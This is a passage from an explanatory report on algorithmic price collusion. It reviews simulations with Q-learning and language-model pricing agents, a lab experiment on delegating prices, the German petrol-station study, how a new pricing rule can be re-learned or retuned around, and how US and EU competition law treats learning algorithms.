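Two prices are a drastic simplification, and profits in this game contain no chance element. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, allow any price within a range and add random variation in demand. Each seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, works out the price that would earn the most, and adds a small random change. In one of their examples, with no production costs,

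sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

The competitive price is about 1.56 and the monopoly price about 2.08. Suppose the rival's price happens to rise and fall one for one with the seller's own. The seller then loses only 0.6 units of sales for each unit it adds to its price, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. It therefore underestimates how sensitive buyers are to its price and charges 2.5 ÷ (2 × 0.6) = 2.08, the monopoly price. If the two prices vary independently, the seller estimates the true loss of 1 unit, and prices move towards the competitive price of 1.56.

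Wu and Zeevi prove that prices converge to the competitive level if all such sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate. If the experiments shrink over time, average prices still settle, but at a level that depends on chance. In simulations where both sellers reduced their experiments at the same pace, prices ended above the competitive level in most runs. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level.

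It is less clear which kind of program firms would choose. Douglas and colleagues point out that permanent randomness costs a firm money and that the best methods for a single seller phase it out or avoid it altogether. But in Wu and Zeevi's market, a seller that experiments more than its rivals learns more about demand than they do, which pushes every seller to keep experimenting. Sellers who include rivals' prices in their estimates earn more still, and a market of such sellers also converges to the competitive price. They use rivals' prices only to find the best price for the next round and don't consider how rivals will respond later. Tracking rivals' prices is therefore not enough to produce collusion, which can also arise when sellers ignore those prices.

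### When people choose whether to delegate

In all these simulations, the researchers decided which sellers used an algorithm. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let 300 laboratory participants decide whether to use one. Pairs of participants set whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers would pay up to 4 and all bought from the cheaper seller, so the monopoly price was 4. Prices up to 2 counted as competitive.

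The algorithm had learned its strategy beforehand through Q-learning and did not change it during the experiment. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 in the last round, or if both had charged 1. After any other round, it charged 1. When both sellers let the algorithm set their prices, they got the monopoly price every time.

A third of the participants set their own prices throughout. Another third could hand over all pricing decisions to an algorithm at the start of each of five games, and the rest could ask for recommendations they were free to override. Take-up averaged 53% for full delegation and 82% for recommendations, and fell over the five games in both groups. In the first game, full delegation raised the average market price to about 3.2, compared with 2.5 among people without the algorithm. By the fifth game, people without the algorithm had learned to keep prices at about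 3.1, while the market price was 2.7 with full delegation and 2.2 with recommendations.

Undercutting explains much of the fall under full delegation. In about a third of the markets where only one seller had delegated, the other repeatedly charged 3, taking every customer, and then charged 1 to end the punishment. This earned the undercutter at most 105 per round on average, less than the 120 it could have earned by staying at 4. But it left the rival with about 15, and Normann and colleagues think many participants cared more about beating the other seller than about their own profit. Participants who had been undercut this way had good reason not to delegate again.

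Recommendations failed for a different reason. When the algorithm recommended a price of 1, participants chose a higher price between 32% and 43% of the time. These overrides prolonged the low prices because the algorithm would not recommend 4 again until both sellers had charged 1.

The experiment gives a reason to doubt that software that colludes perfectly with copies of itself will raise prices wherever firms can buy it. The result might be different with a program that kept learning, which might find a better response to repeated undercutting, or with managers, who may care less than laboratory participants about beating a rival.

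### What raises prices, and what reading changes

High prices are more likely when sellers' prices move together, when agents are instructed to favour long-run profit over undercutting, and when few sellers compete. They are less likely when sellers experiment steadily and independently, or when a rival is impatient or committed to undercutting. Access to rivals' prices can raise or lower prices. Removing it from one language model lowered prices in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, but sellers who estimate demand need the same information to find the competitive price quickly.

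Unlike the other programs, language models can be given a new rule in writing. A Q-learning program cannot read, so it adapts only by revising its table over many rounds. In the experiments with language models, the model stayed the same throughout and only the text in the prompt changed. Adding a rule to the prompt can change the very next price, with no retraining. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price was 1.04, close to cost, instead of 2.31.

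Telling an agent to value future profit less does not always have the effect that theory predicts. Fish and colleagues used a version of P2 that told GPT-4 agents that profit now is better than profit later, which should make collusion harder. The average price barely changed (1.685, against 1.689 without the instruction), and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues did get competitive prices from DeepSeek-R1 with a discount factor of 0, a much blunter instruction to ignore future profit.

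The first price after a rule begins may not last either. The prompt still contains up to 100 rounds of prices from before the change, as well as notes that the model wrote under the old rule. As new rounds replace the old ones, the agent receives evidence of what its rival now does and what each price now earns, and its prices can change again. This is also re-learning, but it happens in the text and could be over within days. Retraining can change prices separately. When a vendor replaces one model with another, the same instructions can lead to different prices, as P1 did with GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A regulator testing a rule on language models would have to run the test until the old history has dropped out of the prompt, and repeat it when the model changes.

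## What happened when petrol stations adopted pricing software?

The first large study of pricing software in a real market covered German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that stations which adopted it increased their retail margins (the pre-tax retail price minus the wholesale cost), but only if they had competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software.

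German stations must report each price change within a minute to a public database that drivers use to compare prices. The database gave the team detailed prices for about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. But no public record shows which stations use pricing software, and stations and vendors are secretive about it, so the team had to work it out from the prices.

### How the team identified adopters

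Vendors promise that their software reacts quickly and continuously to the market, so a station's pricing should change noticeably when it starts using it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, list the four markers that the team checked at each station:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its price responded to shocks in the price of crude oil
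- how strongly its price responded to changes in the local weather.

For each marker, the team looked for a structural break, meaning a lasting change in the pattern. They split the station's history at each eligible week in turn and measured how much better two separate averages fitted the data than a single one. They took the week with the greatest improvement as the most likely date of a break.

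A break in one marker could have many causes, such as a new manager who changes prices more often. The team therefore counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers had their most likely breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, around the time the software reached the German market.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), an earlier working paper with the same title, gives more detail but used only three markers (the first two above and the average size of a price change). Stations with a break in the first marker went from about six price changes a day to nine. Those with a break in the second took 54 minutes on average to follow a competitor's price change, down from just over an hour, which is a modest improvement for software that could respond within seconds.

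### Why the estimate relies on brands

Even before the software was available, the stations that later adopted it were in more densely populated areas and had more competitors than the rest. They may also have had better managers, but the data do not include management quality. A simple comparison of margins before and after adoption showed hardly any effect, though such differences could have hidden one.

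They therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes a station more likely to adopt but does not affect its margin in any other way. They based it on the station's brand, because a brand's headquarters can encourage adoption through training, technical support and subsidies, for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. The team could not observe headquarters' decisions either, so they used the share of the brand's other stations that they had identified as adopters.

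Suppose 30% of one brand's stations have adopted the software and 10% of another's. According to the 2021 estimates, a station of the first brand is about 13 percentage points more likely to have adopted it than a similar station of the second. If margins have risen by 0.1 cents per litre more at the first brand than at the second, the method attributes the whole difference to the additional adopters, which implies that each raised its margin by 0.1 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.8 cents per litre.

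This reasoning fails if brands differ in some other way that affects margins. For example, if a brand changed its entire pricing policy in 2017 without buying any software, many of its stations might show breaks, and the effect of the new policy would look like an effect of adoption. The most useful check is a second instrument, the availability and quality of local broadband, which most of the software needs. Broadband varies by area rather than by brand, and using it produced similar but somewhat larger estimates. However, areas with fast internet may also differ in other ways that affect petrol prices.

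### How much margins rose

Clark and Ershov report that adopting pricing software raised a station's margin by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all the stations had adopted the software than where none had. The average margin in the data was 8.3 cents per litre, so these increases are roughly 1.2 and 3.3 cents per litre.

Earlier versions of the study reported different figures. The 2021 working paper put the average increase at 9%. For two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software, a 2020 version reported 28% and the 2021 version 38%. Even after publication, MSI (2024), which hosted a talk by Ershov, reported 30% for markets with two or three stations.

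The estimated effect on small markets is imprecise because few of them had adopted fully. The 2021 version defined a market as a postcode area and included nearly 1,300 areas with two stations, but both stations adopted in only about 100 of them. The estimated increase of 3.2 cents has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or about 10% to 66% of the usual margin. Where only one of the two stations adopted, neither the market's average margin nor the margin at the other station changed significantly.

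Stations without a competitor in their postcode area show what the software does when there is nobody to collude with. If it raised margins by predicting demand better or tracking wholesale costs more closely, these stations should have benefited too. Their highest prices fell slightly, and their average margin rose by an estimated 0.3 cents, which was not statistically significant. But the standard error was 0.5 cents, so the true increase could have been 0.9 cents, the estimate for stations with competitors. The comparison between fully and partly adopting markets is stronger evidence that competition had weakened.

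### A year's delay and faster responses to price cuts

In the 2021 version, the team also followed two-station markets over time after both stations had adopted.

| Time since both adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre (95% interval) | Change in chance of answering a rival's cut within five minutes | Change in share of days with undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | +6 points | −3 points |
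| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 (0.0 to 2.4) | +8 points | −6 points |
| More than 12 months | +3.9 (0.4 to 7.4) | +23 points | −21 points |

Assad and colleagues conclude that margins did not change for about a year and then rose. The figures also fit a gradual increase that was too small to detect at first. The last row is based on few markets, because most adopters started in 2017 and the data end in December 2018.

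The stations' responses to each other changed in a way that would discourage price cuts. After both had adopted, a station was more likely to answer its rival's price cut with one of its own within five minutes. It did not become more likely to follow a price increase. The usually dearer station also stopped undercutting the cheaper one, which it had done on about 10% of days in markets without adopters. (A fall of 21 points from a starting level of 10% is impossible, so the estimate in the table is a better guide to the direction than to the size.)

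If a rival matches every price cut within minutes, a station that undercuts wins almost no extra customers, and both stations end up charging less. Matching resembles the punishment in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, but is milder because the simulated algorithms responded to a cut by going below it.

Part of this finding is circular, because the team used faster responses to rivals as one of the signs of adoption. This circularity cannot explain why the change affected price cuts but not price increases, or why it grew over time. The team also reclassified stations without using response speed, and the increase in margins remained.

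### Could the team have misidentified the adopters?

Some markers will break at nearly the same time by chance. The 2021 version searched about 109 weeks for each station. If two markers broke in random weeks, they would fall within four weeks of each other 7% or 8% of the time, and with three markers, at least one pair would do so about a fifth of the time. Most stations had only two usable markers because the response marker required a competitor of another brand within a kilometre. Under these assumptions, the test would label between 1,700 and 1,900 stations as adopters even if none had bought software, compared with the 3,323 the team identified.

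More than half of the adopters' breaks fell in the spring and summer of 2017, about twice as many as chance would produce. But nearly every station tested had a significant break in how often it changed its price, and almost half of those breaks fell in the same months. Something seems to have changed pricing at far more stations than the team counted as adopters. The cause could have been software the team failed to detect, competitors' reactions to the software, or a separate change in the market.

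Assad and colleagues argue that their estimates are too low because they probably missed some adopters. Missing adopters does lower the estimate in a simple comparison between adopters and other stations, but it can raise an estimate that uses an instrument. In the example with two brands, suppose the true difference in adoption is 26 percentage points and the test detects only half of it. The calculation then spreads the 0.1-cent difference in margins over half as many stations as it should, and gives an effect of 0.8 cents per adopter when the true effect is 0.4 cents. Misidentified adopters therefore cast more doubt on the size of the published increases than on their direction.

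The team also considered whether a station might look like an adopter only because it was reacting to a competitor's adoption. In 390 of the two-station markets, only one station ever showed the required breaks, so this cannot have happened everywhere. The results stayed the same when the team left out the roughly 30 markets where both stations seemed to adopt in the same month.

### Fast software can raise prices without collusion

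Software that reacts quickly can raise prices even if it follows a fixed rule and nobody colludes. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used high-frequency data to show that some online retailers can change prices more often than their rivals and respond to those rivals automatically. In their model of competition between firms with different pricing speeds, simple algorithms can raise prices and make them differ more between sellers.

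For example, suppose that in the two-seller market from the simulations, one seller sets its price once a week and the other can respond immediately with whatever price earns it the most. The slow seller knows that the fast one will respond to a low price by cutting its own price, so it gains less from a low price than if both chose at the same time. Its most profitable choice is about 1.64, and the fast seller responds with about 1.55. Both prices are above the competitive price of 1.473, although the fast seller never punishes the slow one and considers only its current profit.

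This does not fit the German results well. It implies that prices should also rise when only one station has fast software, but Assad and colleagues found no such increase. A policy of matching competitors' prices is harder to rule out. In 2015, Shell promised loyalty-card customers that it would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and two studies that the team cites found that average petrol prices rose very quickly afterwards. Pricing software could apply such a rule at every station without learning anything. The delay is the main argument against this explanation, since a fixed matching rule should have raised margins within weeks. But stations may have needed time to learn that undercutting was no longer profitable, and people as well as programs could have learned this.

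The team considers bad learning an unlikely cause, because margins should then have started high and fallen as the programs learned to compete. In Germany, margins slowly rose instead. But the sellers that Wu and Zeevi studied can drift towards high prices as they learn, while ignoring their rivals. The slow rise in margins does not rule this out, although such drift would not explain why stations became quicker to match price cuts.

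Competing stations may also have bought software from the same supplier, which could then have pooled their data or coordinated their prices without any program learning to collude by itself. Assad and colleagues do not know which stations shared a supplier and recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of the software in use. In California, a proposed class action filed in June 2026 accuses petrol station operators of colluding through software from Kalibrate, according to Rico (2026). Kalibrate has also had contracts with German petrol brands, but the German study contains no evidence that Kalibrate or any other supplier coordinated prices.

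### Amazon and rental housing

Evidence from other markets is mixed, and much of it concerns software that does not learn. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) cites 2023 research that found rule-based tools were still far more common in online retail than tools based on reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning.

Normann and colleagues cite Musolff's 2024 study of Amazon as part of the evidence that adopting pricing software can raise prices. The study examined rule-based repricing tools. Some sellers respond to price wars between these tools with rules that regularly reset their price to a high level, as RepricerExpress's sleep mode does. This tends to lead competitors' programs to raise their prices too. The software only follows these rules, although the sellers who choose them may well have learned from experience.

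Other data from Amazon link pricing algorithms to lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, a 2025 study, covers more than 2,000 search terms and about 2 million products. In its simulations, Q-learning programs that chose both prices and advertising bids could settle on prices below the competitive level. Consistent with this, prices on Amazon were lower in markets where algorithmic pricing was common and searching took shoppers a lot of effort. This correlation across markets does not mean that algorithms lower prices for all products. It does suggest that results for petrol, where sellers do not bid for a place in search results, may not carry over to online marketplaces.

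Calder-Wang and Kim's study of US rental housing avoids the main weakness of the German study because it uses collected information on which property managers had adopted the software, instead of inferring adoption from rents. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in downturns, as one would expect if it helped managers respond to demand. But rents also tended to be higher where more of the market used it. This software can draw on data from many competing landlords, the practice behind the litigation against the supplier RealPage, so the results provide little evidence about programs that learn separately.

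### Did the German software learn to collude?

The German study provides the best field evidence for learning, but the researchers never observed the software in use. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that a program from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to German stations since the summer. The company later told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany.

A published description of a2i's program shows how hard it is to tell what such software can learn. A neural network predicts results from inputs including the station's prices and sales and its competitors' prices, and the program then chooses prices to meet the station's goals. The description mentions neither Q-learning nor deliberate experiments. A program that predicts competitors' behaviour from the past and picks the best price for the moment cannot learn a reward and punishment scheme, but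 one that plans a sequence of prices might. The description suggests that a2i's program looks ahead, at least over a day.

The delay of about a year doesn't closely match the simulations either. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year. Even if the software reconsidered its price every five minutes, it would make only about 105,000 decisions in that time, far fewer than the 850,000 rounds that Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed. If the German programs did learn to collude, they must have learned faster than plain Q-learning or trained on past data before they went live.

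People may also have contributed to the delay. Assad and colleagues note that the human-run vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise their prices. A software provider reported that 80–90% of station owners leave its program's default operation alone, so it is less likely that owners were constantly adjusting it. Vendors could still have changed the settings or updated the program during that year, and the prices alone don't show who or what caused the change.

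More field studies of this kind would not settle the question, because researchers usually have to infer even whether a firm uses pricing software. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026) identified US firms that use AI for pricing from their job advertisements, and found that adoption helped firms grow faster and become more profitable. But researchers cannot tell from an advertisement how a program responds to a competitor. To establish that software had learned to collude by itself, they would need its code or a record of its decisions and updates, and ideally a way to test how it responds to price cuts they choose.

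The German stations were adapting to new software, not to a new rule, so the study contains no direct evidence on re-learning. But margins rose slowly, which suggests that an evaluation of a new rule, such as Germany's 2026 rule allowing price increases only at noon, might have to run for more than a year.

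## How can algorithms and firms adapt to a new rule?

Over a year, pricing software can adapt to a new rule by learning, and the firm using it can also adjust the settings, buy a different product, or go back to setting some prices by hand. An evaluation of the rule has to allow for all of these responses, because they happen at different speeds and leave different evidence.

The slowest response needs no decision by anyone. The algorithm re-learns under the new rule, while its learning method and settings stay the same.

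A firm can also change its algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate, the amount of exploration or the discount factor, or replace the algorithm altogether, and it can do either overnight. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), algorithms more advanced than Q-learning learned to collude much faster than the programs of Calvano and colleagues in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. A regulator who has measured how long one program takes to re-learn therefore can't assume that its replacement will take as long. Firms' choices may also depend on the tools vendors offer. In the experiment behind *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, participants built their own pricing algorithms on a dashboard. Most of the features the researchers added, such as ready-made strategies and advice from a language model, raised prices because participants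 chose higher starting prices and more cooperative designs.

Finally, a firm can change the algorithm's inputs or outputs without changing its code. A manager might enter a cost above the true one, or overrule a price that looks too low, as participants often did in the experiment by Normann and colleagues. Comparing the code before and after the rule would not reveal either change.

### The Lucas critique

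Economists call this general problem the Lucas critique. People adjust their decisions to the policy they live under, so they may not behave the same way under a different one. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the statistical models that economists used to advise governments. In past data, output was higher when inflation was higher, and the models implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation.

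Lucas attributed the pattern to firms' limited information. When the price of a firm's product rises, the firm can't immediately tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. If it is used to 2% inflation and prices rise by 4%, it mistakes part of the increase for higher demand and produces more. Once 4% is normal, it stops making this mistake and output returns to its usual path. The old data showed a real relationship between inflation and output, but that relationship disappears when a government tries to exploit it.

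Judging a policy by its first few months does not avoid the problem of adaptation because, as Lucas pointed out, some policies change behaviour immediately. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, people right away spend a larger share of their after-tax income. Slower changes also belong in the evaluation.

The Lucas critique also applies to pricing rules, although Lucas assumed that people choose the best response to a policy they understand. A manager can read a regulation and prepare for it before it takes effect, but a Q-learning program cannot. The critique gives a reason to expect prices to change again after a rule begins, but it does not predict how fast or in which direction. Some econometricians doubt that it explains many of the failures of real forecasting models, so its importance for any particular rule needs testing.

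### What a rule can change

Different rules alter different parts of the market. The predictions below come from theory and assume that sellers keep looking for higher profits.

| What the rule changes | Example | Predicted adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm observes | Ban on using rivals' prices | It infers rivals' prices from its own sales, or learns without them |
| When prices may move | Minimum time between price changes | Undercutting becomes more attractive, because retaliation comes later |
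| What a price earns | Penalty above a set price | Prices settle just below the trigger |
| Which algorithms firms may use | Only methods that end at the competitive price | Firms choose the permitted settings that earn the most along the way |
| Who takes part | Easier entry for new sellers | Algorithms re-learn against new rivals, and firms retune them |

Hiding rivals' prices from a seller may not stop it from detecting price cuts. In the two-seller market, a seller charging 1.925 serves 36% of buyers if its rival charges the same, and 22% if the rival cuts its price to 1.662. A seller that knows the demand formula can work out the rival's new price from its own lost sales. In a real market, sales also fall for other reasons, so retaliating against every fall would start needless price wars.

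Conjeaud and colleagues found that when sellers update their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what information their algorithms use. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that regulators should separate information an algorithm needs to find its best price from information that predictably helps it coordinate. This is hard to do because some information, such as a rival's current price, can serve both purposes.

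A simpler weakness of penalties is that sellers can charge just below the price that triggers them. If a penalty applied only above 1.80, two sellers could both charge 1.79 and still have a profit gain of almost 90%.

A regulator could instead restrict which learning methods firms may use. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) raises this option and the question of how to enforce it. But Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* that approving only algorithms that reliably end at the competitive price would not be enough. In their model, two firms choose between a high and a low price. Their algorithms gradually shift towards the low price and always end there, whatever the settings. The firms choose only how fast their algorithms learn.

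An algorithm that learns fast starts undercutting sooner, which wins customers. In some markets, though, its low price makes the rival's algorithm cut prices sooner too, which shortens the profitable period. In a numerical example where the rival learns at speed 1 and both algorithms begin by charging the high price 90% of the time, the other firm earns the most by learning at a speed of about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that in some markets of this kind both firms choose moderate speeds, and prices stay high for a long time.

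Slow learning can be profitable in this way only if a firm gains more by switching from the high price to the low price when its rival charges the low price than when its rival charges the high price. Where this condition fails, each firm wants to learn as fast as it can. The two-seller market meets the condition for the competitive and monopoly prices. Switching from the monopoly price of 1.925 to the competitive price of 1.473 gains a firm 0.105 a round against a rival at 1.473, and 0.030 against a rival at 1.925. The proof has further requirements, so this does not establish that firms in that market would choose to learn slowly.

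### An illustration: frozen prices

Suppose a rule lets sellers change their prices only once every k rounds. A short calculation shows when the threat of retaliation would still deter a price cut. It illustrates the theory and measures nothing about real software. It assumes that:

- both sellers charge 1.925 and may change their prices only at the same moments
- costs, demand and the number of sellers stay the same
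- after any cut, both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.473 permanently, starting at the next permitted change
- the discount factor δ applies to every round.

A seller that cuts its price to 1.662 gains 0.0742 a round, as before, but now for k rounds instead of one. The loss of 0.1146 a round starts only after that. Adding up the discounted gains and losses, and cancelling the factor that they share, the cut does not pay if

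0.0742 × (1 − δ^k) ≤ 0.1146 × δ^k

which holds when δ^k is at least about 0.39. With δ = 0.95, coordination remains possible for freezes of up to about 18 rounds (0.95^18 is 0.397 and 0.95^19 is 0.377). Under a milder threat, in which both sellers charge 1.473 for one frozen period and then return to 1.925, δ^k has to be at least 0.65 and the limit is 8 rounds.

A regulator could not just set the freeze at 19 rounds, because 0.95 is a setting from the simulations, not an estimate of how patient firms are. If a firm values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today, and nothing else in the market changed, the threat of permanent competition would deter it from cutting its price even under a rule that froze prices for almost nine years at a time.

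The effect of a price freeze also depends on how often the software discounts future profits. A Q-learning program applies its discount factor once per update. If it updates only when it is allowed to change its price, it applies the 0.95 factor once per frozen period, however long that is, so undercutting is no more attractive than before. The freeze would then mainly slow learning, since the same number of updates would take k times as long. A freeze makes undercutting more attractive to a program that discounts every round, but its owner can compensate by raising the discount factor. Under a 24-round freeze, a factor of 0.95 gives a δ^k of only 0.29, but raising it to 0.97 gives 0.48, which is enough to deter a price cut again.

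The calculation shows only whether sellers could sustain the high price. Their programs might never find it, particularly if the freeze leaves them fewer chances to learn.

### Would competing designers choose settings that raise prices?

Retuning undermines a rule only if firms acting separately want settings that lead to high prices. Two studies model the choice of settings as a game between the algorithms' designers. Each designer chooses settings once, and then the algorithms compete. A pair of settings is an equilibrium if neither designer could earn more by changing only their own.

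In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) lets designers choose the constant rate at which their Q-learning programs explore. The programs have no memory of past prices. Conjeaud proves that both sellers earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium of this game.

Any designer can choose a program that never explores, and the proof depends on this option. Against a rival that keeps exploring, such a program eventually charges the competitive price permanently and profits whenever the rival charges more. Suppose the only prices are 1.473 and 1.925, and the rival picks one at random a tenth of the time. Once the rival has also settled on 1.473 outside its random picks, it charges 1.925 in 5% of rounds. The program that never explores then earns 0.230 on average, slightly more than the competitive 0.223. No designer would accept a lower profit than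 this option provides. If neither program explores, the pair sometimes gets stuck at high prices, depending on their starting estimates, so the average profit is again above the competitive level.

Conjeaud also simulated the game in the two-seller market and found a second equilibrium, in which both programs explore more than would be best for their combined profit. Simulations of a simpler game suggest that this happens because a program that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and can temporarily exploit a rival that has not yet learned this. Both designers want this advantage, but the extra exploration shortens the periods of high profit. With more players, each designer has less to lose from disrupting cooperation, so they choose more exploration, and profits fall further than they would if exploration stayed the same. A rule that brings in more sellers might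 therefore lower prices partly by changing how firms tune their software.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, designers choose each pricing program's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, with ten possible values for each. The products are identical, the cheaper seller gets every buyer, and each program receives its rival's last price. They simulated all million pairs of settings 40 times each, for 40,000 rounds, and found a single equilibrium, with a discount factor of 0.22 and random prices 28% of the time. At that equilibrium, prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. They conclude that steady high prices require designers to coordinate their settings, which they call "algorithm orchestration" and regard as explicit collusion.

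| | Conjeaud | Carissimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that designers choose | Exploration rate | Learning rate, exploration rate, discount factor |
| What the programs remember | No past prices | Rival's last price |
| Products | Differentiated | Identical |
| Profits that count | Long-run average | Average over all 40,000 rounds, including learning |
| Profits in equilibrium | Above the competitive level | Slightly above the competitive level |

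The treatment of profits during learning is probably the most important difference. If only profits after training count, exploring in the early rounds costs nothing. When Carissimo and colleagues scored designers by what their programs would earn after training, the equilibrium discount factor rose from 0.22 to 0.99 and the exploration rate from 28% to 44%. Firms that lose money on bad prices while their software learns have good reason to choose different settings.

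The two studies also use words differently. Conjeaud calls any profit above the competitive level collusive, even if it comes from a rival's random price increases. His theorem is compatible with profits barely above that level, which is roughly what Carissimo and colleagues found. Their simulations do not fully support their claim about orchestration, because designers could choose only constant exploration rates, not exploration that fades over time, as in the work of Calvano and colleagues. The game therefore cannot show that a competing designer would reject fading exploration.

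A firm might avoid most of the profit lost during learning by training its software before using it. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) have firms choose among trained programs and decide how fast the programs keep learning. Every round counts towards profit. They evaluated the Q-learning programs after 10,000 rounds, about three months at one price change every 15 minutes. When both sellers had a cost of 1, equilibrium choices led to profit gains of about 50% to 70%. When one seller's cost was 0.8, that seller mostly chose a competitive program and collusion did not persist.

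Firms' separate choices can lead to high prices even when the firms care about profits from the first day, but this result depends on free training in a simulated market with the same costs and demand as the real one. A new rule changes the real market, so a firm would have to retrain its software in a simulation that includes the rule.

How often firms can change their algorithms also matters. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) presents a theoretical model in which sellers can revise their algorithms only at random moments, while the algorithms respond to each other's prices much faster. Some collusion is inevitable in this model, partly because each seller is committed to its algorithm until the next revision. By this reasoning, a regulator that made firms seek approval for every change might strengthen the commitment that helps keep prices high.

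### Testing a remedy before and after re-learning

A test of a remedy should therefore measure prices and profits several times:

1. Train the algorithms without the rule until prices settle, and measure.
2. Impose the rule and measure at once.
3. Let the same algorithms learn under the rule until prices settle again, and measure.
4. Let each designer retune or replace their algorithm to raise their own profit, allow the algorithms to learn again, and measure once more.

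Whether the 24-round freeze appears to work can depend heavily on when a regulator checks. Suppose the programs discount every round at 0.95 and only the threat of retaliation keeps their prices at 1.925. Just after the rule begins, they still charge 1.925 because nothing in their tables has changed. Once they re-learn, undercutting becomes profitable and prices should fall. If the designers then raise the discount factor to 0.97, the programs can sustain the high price again. A regulator would therefore call the rule useless if it checked only before the programs re-learned, but a success if it stopped checking after they re-learned and before the designers raised the discount factor.

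Trained Q-learning programs hardly explore, so a researcher may have to restart exploration before the programs can discover what the new rule makes profitable. Exploration involves trying random prices, which would disturb the market even without the rule. The test therefore also needs a comparison group that goes through the same steps without the rule, or the researcher might attribute that disturbance to the rule. Simulations also leave out managers who override prices or enter false costs. Researchers would need experiments with people to include them.

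Research on marketplace rules already covers part of this test. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, searched for rules that a shopping site could use to decide which sellers to show. Q-learning sellers first adapt to a candidate rule, and nothing that happens in this phase counts towards its score. The researchers then stop the sellers' learning and score the rule by consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, extend the method to sellers whose costs the platform cannot see. (In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a rule and the others respond.)

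Both studies measure results after the sellers' programs have re-learned, but neither lets designers retune those programs in response to the rule. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' method, sellers also start learning from scratch under each candidate rule. A rule that prevents high prices among untrained programs might not bring prices down once high prices are established.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that counting the adjustment period in a rule's score can favour a rule that does worse in the end, although they accept that this period may matter in its own right. It would matter in a real market, because re-learning could take months and buyers would pay the prices charged in the meantime. If costs or competitors changed before the algorithms finished re-learning, the market might never reach the prices measured at the end of the test.

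## Do laws on shared data and shared software reach algorithms that learn alone?

Competition law in the United States and the European Union applies when firms coordinate, and most new laws on pricing software apply when rivals share a supplier or confidential data. Sellers whose programs learn separately, from their own profits and their rivals' posted prices, do neither, so these laws mostly don't cover them. They do cover software that pools rivals' data, but that software can learn again after it loses the data.

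### What counts as coordination

To find a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, US courts require an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade, but it need not be written or spoken. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explains that plaintiffs can rely on circumstantial evidence, but that parallel prices alone are not enough. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two factors prove little, because each seller has reason to avoid a price war even without an agreement.

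Article 101 of the EU treaty also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The EU Court of Justice has long held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, but may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans. In its 1993 wood pulp judgment, the court ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

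Competitors can make contact through shared software. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about capping online discounts at 3%. The court held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it. Two programs that only read each other's posted prices have no comparable contact.

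Article 102 can apply to firms that have had no contact with each other. It prohibits the abuse of a dominant position by "one or more undertakings", so several firms can be dominant together. The conditions for collective dominance come from *Airtours* (2002), a merger case. Each firm must be able to see what the others are doing and must expect retaliation if it departs from the common policy, and customers and outside competitors must be unable to undo the result. These conditions closely match tacit collusion. The European Commission's September 2026 guidelines on Article 102 are relevant to collective dominance, but guidelines cannot change the treaty, which prohibits abuse and not dominance itself. A case against sellers whose algorithms learn separately would still have to show that the sellers charged unfairly high prices or abused their position in some other way.

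### One supplier, several hotels

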